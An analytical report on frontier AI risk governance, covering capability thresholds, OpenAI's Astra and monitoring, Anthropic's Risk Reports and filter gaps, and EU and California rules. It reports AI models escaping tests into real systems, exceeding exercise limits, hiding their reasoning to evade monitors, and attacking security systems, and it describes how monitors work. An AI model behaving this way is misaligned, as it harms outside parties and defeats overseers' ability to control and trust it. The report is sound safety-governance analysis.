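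In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. The company called the decision precautionary, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

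These early decisions don't show how often the rule is right. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the model may never have had the ability, or nobody may have tried. A developer could learn more by retesting the same model later with better methods, and could publish whether it had crossed the threshold.

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Safeguards of this kind are not available for an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can train the model a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot monitor them or take the model back. OpenAI's researchers therefore assumed that someone would retrain its gpt-oss models this way, and did so themselves before the models' release in August 2025.

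OpenAI trained a version of its larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It rewarded the model for solving problems related to making a biological threat, with access to a web browser, and had it practise on hacking challenges. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, although the specially trained version might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

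The test assumes that the safeguard has failed and that the attacker is as skilled as OpenAI's own staff, which few attackers are. As with the cautious steps in a safety case, passing under these assumptions is much more informative than failing would have been. But the test covers only the training methods of 2025, and people will still have the model if someone finds better ones later.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

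A developer that tests a model only occasionally may discover late that the model has crossed a threshold. To avoid this, Google DeepMind sets an *alert threshold* below each of its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The alert is meant to come early enough that the model will not reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In April 2026 the company also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for less severe but still significant risks.

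Suppose a model reaches the critical level when it solves 50 per cent of a set of tasks, successive models improve by 5 percentage points a month, and the developer runs a full assessment every four months. Models can gain 20 points between assessments, so the alert should be at 30 per cent or lower. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, models just below the alert will reach the critical level in about two months. The developer then has to assess models twice as often or lower the alert to 10 per cent. Google DeepMind says it may do either if faster progress makes its buffer too small.

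The buffer therefore depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve, rather than how often people will misuse them. This forecast is easier to check because developers see new results every few months, but it can still be wrong if an ability appears suddenly.

After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level before deciding whether to add safeguards. If the model is still far from that level, the company may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when an easy test has produced a false alarm, but it also lets a company under pressure to release a model move the threshold instead of responding to the alert. An outsider would therefore want to see how often the company moves the threshold and why.

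For misuse, Google DeepMind assumes that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. It drops this assumption for models that could automate AI research because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore also look at how much its models speed up its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had automated some parts of this research but had not significantly accelerated it overall.

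### The model that OpenAI was not watching

By late July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that outside experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in two ways, one of which is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The experts had to judge whether the break-in met that description.

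OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The main weakness of any capability trigger is that the safeguards will be missing when the developer has failed to recognise a dangerous ability. If OpenAI had assumed from the start that its models had this ability, it would have had monitoring in place, but it would also have been monitoring many harmless models.

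### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI was then developing a different model, Astra. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). All its earlier models had been at High or below.

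In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August, it paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security requirements and continued other work on the model. This fits the promise if the new requirements count as the standard the framework called for, or if the promise applies only to a model that has definitely crossed the threshold. The framework does not specify how much of the response is required when OpenAI merely cannot rule out that a model is Critical.

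On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra had reached Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

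That is strong evidence of ability, much stronger than a high score on an old test. However, the threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples come from a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI still had to judge how far the result would extend.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The August warning came before the proof, but it was useful because it gave the company almost four weeks to prepare. If OpenAI had waited until 1 September to begin, it would have had to delay the release or release the model with weaker safeguards.

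### The safeguards and their cost

OpenAI ran Astra in more isolated environments, encrypted its stored weights and required a test of the model's alignment before staff could use it. It also monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, during training, testing and ordinary work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful and expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a single event.

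OpenAI estimates that monitoring a job adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the model, though this varies a lot. The estimate does not include delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and it restarted its largest planned run only on 28 August. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of monitoring the public version, though its *Safety overview* (2026) calls that cost significant.

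OpenAI's Astra is harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol. When attackers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If the failures were independent, an attacker making ten attempts would still have a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, so the other layers of protection matter. OpenAI also tested whether the models would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

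The monitoring may be less reliable than these results suggest. It depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI added in a later correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

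OpenAI applied version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, to Astra. In August 2026, it announced that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training more fully. In late September, it was still working out how to codify its new practices.

### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

OpenAI warned before the release that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, and might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security, especially long ones. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders planned for later.

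When a safeguard blocks tasks, the share that are legitimate depends on how common malicious tasks are, which the trigger rule lets developers ignore. Suppose that 1 task in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 90 per cent of malicious tasks and 1 per cent of legitimate ones. In a million tasks, it blocks 90 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, so more than 99 per cent of the blocked tasks are legitimate. If 1 task in 100 were malicious, about 52 per cent of the blocked tasks would be legitimate.

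This may still be worthwhile if each of the 90 could have led to a disaster and the others lost only a few minutes, but it is not if defenders lose the time they need to repair flaws before attackers find them. When deciding whether to have a filter, a developer can assume that someone will try to misuse the model. When deciding how strict to make it, the developer needs at least a rough estimate of how many people will try. OpenAI did this in part by refusing a wider range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk.

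### Why a company might not want to know

A threshold that triggers burdensome safeguards also gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has reached it. Under Anthropic's old *Responsible Scaling Policy*, reaching a higher threshold could have required very expensive security or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, when Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, it concluded that these requirements had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, which could mislead everyone about the risk.

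If safeguards cost $500 million and would prevent $20 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, they are worth having for society when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2.5 per cent. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, it gains from them only when the chance is above 25 per cent. Between those figures, the company does better by finding that the evidence is not yet clear. Staff can reach that finding without lying, by choosing a slightly easier test or asking for one more round of analysis.

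Anthropic's other reason was that if it paused and less careful companies did not, it might fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore dropped its implied commitment to pause. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards, but turned some stronger measures, including security meant to withstand theft by a state, into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised regular public reports on overall risk and a list of nonbinding safety goals in place of the old commitments.

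Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept much of this reasoning but point out drawbacks to dropping the promise to pause. A company that broke such a promise by releasing a model without adequate safeguards would face public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. A pause would also be a credible signal that the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but explains why the company is going ahead anyway won't have the same effect. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

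They nevertheless prefer the new policy to one that Anthropic would not have followed. The old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Keeping the pause and relying on that clause would have given Anthropic a different bad incentive, to argue that its own model added little to the risk.

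Cheaper safeguards give a company more reason to admit that a model has crossed a threshold only if the cost falls by a larger proportion than the protection. Suppose a weaker response costs a tenth as much, $50 million, but also prevents only a tenth of the harm. The company still gains from declaring the threshold reached only when the chance is above 25 per cent, and society gets much less protection when it does. The incentive would improve more directly if the company had to bear more of the harm, or if somebody else decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

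Astra shows that a company will sometimes declare that a model has reached a safety threshold even when doing so is expensive. OpenAI did so twice, first provisionally and then definitely, and accepted delays and higher computing costs. But it did this soon after a public break-in, when outsiders were already asking whether it had passed its limits, and it released the model within four weeks of the first warning. A harder test would be a model that took a year to make safe enough to release.

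Shared rules would reduce the competitive part of the problem, since a company that declared a threshold reached would not lose ground to rivals that had to do the same. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes this, it should push harder for regulation. Google DeepMind notes in its framework that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). Even with shared standards, each company would still test its own models. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on tests of Astra, but it made the threshold decision itself.

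## How developers and regulators judge the risk that remains

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and then that it was safe enough to release. A developer can hardly decide whether to release a model without judging how likely severe harm still is with the safeguards in place. Developers mostly express this judgement in words such as "low", and neither the European Union nor California requires a number.

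### What Anthropic has to report

Anthropic promises to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026. Each report covers all publicly available models, as well as models used only by Anthropic's staff if those models pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones.

For each threat, Anthropic has to set out the evidence, the safeguards and the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It promises to admit that a model poses a significant risk even if competitors' models add just as much. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what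 it has done to warn the public.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If the argument about competitors plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

The policy sets no maximum level of risk. It requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that readers need to judge the overall risk. Anthropic's own officers or governing bodies decide whether these conditions hold. The trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not request one of the August report. METR later reviewed parts of that report anyway.

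### Four ratings, six months apart

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The August report mainly covered Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model, "Model 2", which Anthropic does not plan to release.

| Threat | February | August | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low | Incidents in cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain |
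| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before | Models outgrew the best tests |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low | Anthropic found that some users had had no filters |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change in the rating |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that Anthropic's report has no separate chapter on cyberattacks, even though incidents in cybersecurity tests changed the misalignment rating.

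In February, Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its risk rating of "very low". By August, Anthropic was testing models on problems that its own staff had once had to diagnose. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 per cent of the problems, and Mythos 5 found the cause of 50.3 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

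Anthropic's research threshold is crossed if models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the pace itself must have doubled, so the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened, however much it contributes. In August Anthropic believed that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two.

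In November METR, which had extensive access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it doubted the finding about capability, because it found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning. The doubt matters because crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review.

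### Filters that were off for eleven months

For known weapons, the February risk rating depended on filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had since found that contractors who rated its models' answers had used the models without the biological filters for eleven months, because the system had labelled their traffic as internal. About 50,000 people exchanged 133 million messages with the models without these filters. In August, Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

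The gap itself probably did little harm. If one person in ten million wants to make a biological weapon, the expected number among 50,000 contractors is 0.005. Even if such people were a hundred times as common among contractors, it would be 0.5. Anthropic worried more that it might have other gaps of the same kind. It had assumed in its February estimate that the filters were on, and testing how well a filter works cannot reveal that some users don't have one.

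Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's numerical estimates of the risk from new weapons. Anthropic put the chance that any one capable group would try to make such a weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that somebody would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Anthropic cites overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what these figures would give for ten groups.

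The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and Anthropic describes the risk as "low, with substantial uncertainty". Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too optimistic, particularly about accidents. He also objects that the chance of success must depend on how much help AI gives. He can make these objections only because Anthropic published the figures. If it had only called the risk "low", readers could not have disputed the separate steps behind that judgment.

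### The argument about misalignment, claim by claim

Anthropic's misalignment rating concerns models that people rely on heavily inside powerful organisations, especially AI companies. Such a model might, for example, distort safety research or tamper with the training of its successors. In February Anthropic judged the severity of sabotage by how much it would raise the chance of a later global catastrophe, and gave priority to sabotage that would raise that chance by at least half, for instance from 2 to 3 per cent.

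The August argument starts from a sum much like the one for stolen weights. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. Some it already knows about. Some might be unknown and *pervasive*, appearing in a wide range of situations, and some might be unknown and *context-dependent*, appearing only in situations too unusual for tests to cover. For each kind, the risk is

chance that it exists × harm it would do if nobody intervened × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

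Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims.

| | Claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably cannot do much in secret | In tests they are poor at hiding their reasoning and actions |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Models have misbehaved mainly to complete the task they were given |
| 3 | Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models showed none, and models trained to be misaligned were easy to recognise |
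| 4 | Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, which Anthropic finds less convincing here |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | A model would need many attempts, and staff would probably notice one |
| 6 | Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | A model that is bad at secrecy might still give itself away |
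| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough routes to harm | It examined eight and could think of no other important ones |
| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | It would be difficult, and few people would want a catastrophe |

Claim 6 is the closest Anthropic comes to a worst-case assumption. Anthropic assumes that a model is misaligned in many situations and that every test has missed this, and judges it only "somewhat likely" that the harm would be contained. Its low risk rating therefore depends mostly on claim 3, which is an estimate of likelihood. Mowshowitz doubts that containment is even somewhat likely, because staff who failed to notice such misalignment in testing would probably fail to stop it later.

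Anthropic gives its likelihoods in words, so readers must turn them into numbers before combining them. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 per cent. By claims 3 and 6, the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and safeguards fail to contain it is then 2 per cent. A second reader, who takes the same phrases to mean 0.1 per cent and 80 per cent, gets 0.02 per cent. Both accept the argument, but the first reader's estimate of the risk is a hundred times the second's.

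The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic accepts that if claim 1 is wrong, many of the others fail too, since a model that can act in secret could pass the alignment tests and avoid the monitors. In an invented example, Anthropic is 90 per cent sure of claim 1. If the claim is right, hidden misalignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and safeguards would stop half the harm. If it is wrong, the chance is 1 in 20 and safeguards would stop only a tenth. The case in which claim 1 is wrong then contributes ten times as much risk as the case in which it is right. Unless the doubt about claim 1 is very small, it probably matters more than the details of the other seven.

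Mowshowitz accepts claims 1 to 3 for present models, with reservations, but rejects claim 7 because preparing for eight listed dangers shows little about how a company would cope with one it hadn't listed. He also thinks the conclusion contradicts claim 8. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but claim 8 rates one part of the risk as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one part. He would accept "low" and leans towards "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined these terms.

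### Why the misalignment rating rose

Before August, the rating had stayed at "very low" through several new models. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", an increase that the scale was too coarse to show. It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and it wrote that this level of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

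The scale also made a mistake hard for readers to detect. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of its Mythos 5 report from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. Seven weeks later, it raised the official rating to "low". Between those two changes, it had also rated the risk for Opus 5 as "very low".

Two sets of incidents became public in the two weeks before the August report. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three tests run by an outside evaluator. It found the three cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise (21 per cent), Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere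 from about 10 to 36 per cent.

The British rate is nearly 10,000 times the other. The two counts measure slightly different things, and the models and conditions differed. For example, the British institute had deliberately switched on internet access, whereas the outside evaluator had told Claude there was none. Neither rate measures how often a released model would misbehave, because both sets of tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Any single estimate of the likelihood of misbehaviour needs to specify the conditions it applies to.

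Anthropic said it raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain. It did not claim that its main argument had failed. Greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating even if the best guess stays the same, as the three-failure example showed.

But the incidents also count against claim 5, which says that a misaligned model would need many attempts and that staff would probably notice at least one. If staff have an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each of 20 attempts, they will miss all of them only about 12 per cent of the time. But if nobody is watching the place where the attempts happen, they will miss all 20. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only after OpenAI's troubles prompted it to search old records. The missing biological filters also went unnoticed for months, which is direct evidence that gaps in Anthropic's coverage can last.

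Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a fourth break-in, from January, which the July search had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, ten weeks after the August rating, so Anthropic made that rating before it had studied its most striking new evidence in detail.

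In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", for the same reason.

Reviewers outside Anthropic have since gained more freedom. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes. For the November review of automated research, METR saw much more private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important.

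### What OpenAI discloses

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews two reports on a model at the High or Critical threshold, one on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. A committee of the board oversees the process.

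OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm in three areas of risk. But its published tiers describe the capabilities a model must have to reach them. OpenAI often publishes a model's test scores too. It also publishes some evidence about its safeguards, such as the share of forbidden hacking requests that Astra refused.

The framework does not give the probability OpenAI assigns to severe harm once the safeguards are working, or the highest probability it would accept. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI released Astra because it thought the remaining risk was tiny or because it thought a larger risk was worth taking. Anthropic's ratings are vague, but outsiders can at least dispute the conclusions they express.

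### What the European code asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

Developers who sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. They can express these estimates as numbers, words such as "moderate", or cells in a risk matrix. The code therefore allows ratings like Anthropic's "low", but developers must still support them with evidence.

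To decide whether a risk is acceptable, developers define *risk tiers*. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and developers may add the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. These rules apply to the four risks that the code names: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For other risks, developers can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Developers must explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, and may proceed only if they conclude that the risk is acceptable.

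Developers must also leave a *safety margin* for three kinds of error: the model may improve after its assessment, the assessment may be wrong, and the safeguards may fail or people may get round them. For the second kind, developers should consider how accurate similar assessments have proved. Anthropic's missing filters would count as both the second and third kinds, since the safeguard was absent and the February assessment was wrong as a result.

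The code does not set the size of the margin. Developers can leave a margin more easily below a capability tier, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds, than on a scale of verbal ratings. A developer whose scale has only "very low", "low" and "medium" can do little except move up a whole category when it becomes less certain, as Anthropic in effect did in August.

Developers make the first judgement of what risk is acceptable under the code, but the European Commission can challenge it. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines.

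### What California asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its strictest duties apply to developers who train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they assess whether a model has reached one, and how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

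The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The incidents covered include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control. The definition sets exact thresholds for severity, which legislators can choose without any data. It gives no figure for likelihood, and "material" leaves open whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is enough.

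A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but vague ratings are hard to prove false. Breaking the law can cost up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic had put a number on its February rating, readers could have seen how much the missing filters changed it. Anthropic says its *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, and the company deals with legal definitions such as California's in separate documents.

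### Whether the limit should be a number

The December 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

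One of the most common omissions was a *quantitative risk tolerance*, a number for the most risk a company will accept. Most companies also failed to specify which capabilities would make them pause development, or a systematic way to look for unknown risks. The review graded documents, so a company with a poor score may be more careful in practice than its document suggests. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The reviewers also favour numerical methods, and one of them, Malcolm Murray, helped build the nine models of cyberattacks described earlier.

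Other industries do set such limits. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's existing risk of dying quickly in an accident. Engineers dispute whether a given reactor meets this goal, but the goal stays the same from year to year.

One reason to state risks as numbers is that readers can see them change. If Anthropic had given a range in February, April and August, readers could have seen how far the risk rose while the rating remained "very low". Numbers can also be combined across developers, which ratings such as "low" can't be. If five developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes one in a given year is about 1 in 200. And a company that has stated a limit in advance will find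 it harder to decide, with a release date approaching, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

Opponents answer that nobody can estimate these risks well enough to apply a limit. Suppose the limit for new biological weapons were 1 in 1,000 per decade. Anthropic's cited estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, so a developer could claim to be well within the limit while a critic claimed it was twenty times over. A company would be tempted to choose whichever assumptions kept it under the limit. NASA's managers had a precise figure for the Shuttle, 1 in 100,000, and it made them overconfident. A calculation also leaves out whatever the people making it did not think of, and Anthropic's list of eight routes may have such gaps.

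These objections are strong against treating an estimate as a measurement but weaker against stating a tolerance, because deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgement and needs no accident record. Clymer and colleagues' example of a 0.1 per cent limit is meaningful even if nobody can show that a particular model meets it. If a developer publishes an honest range of estimates that extends above the limit, the public learns that the developer is asking it to accept a risk that might be too high, which a rating of "low" would conceal.

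A regulator could start by requiring developers to define terms such as "low" as probability bands, for example between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year. A developer that could not place a risk in one band would have to name all the bands it might fall in. Developers could still use the capability tiers of the European code to decide when to act. The requirement would not stop developers from choosing convenient figures, but reviewers such as METR could then say which band they would have chosen.

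Developers probably should not decide alone how much remaining risk to tolerate, since a company bears only part of the harm. In February Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do good. Mowshowitz can see both sides of that argument but doubts that Anthropic can judge it objectively.
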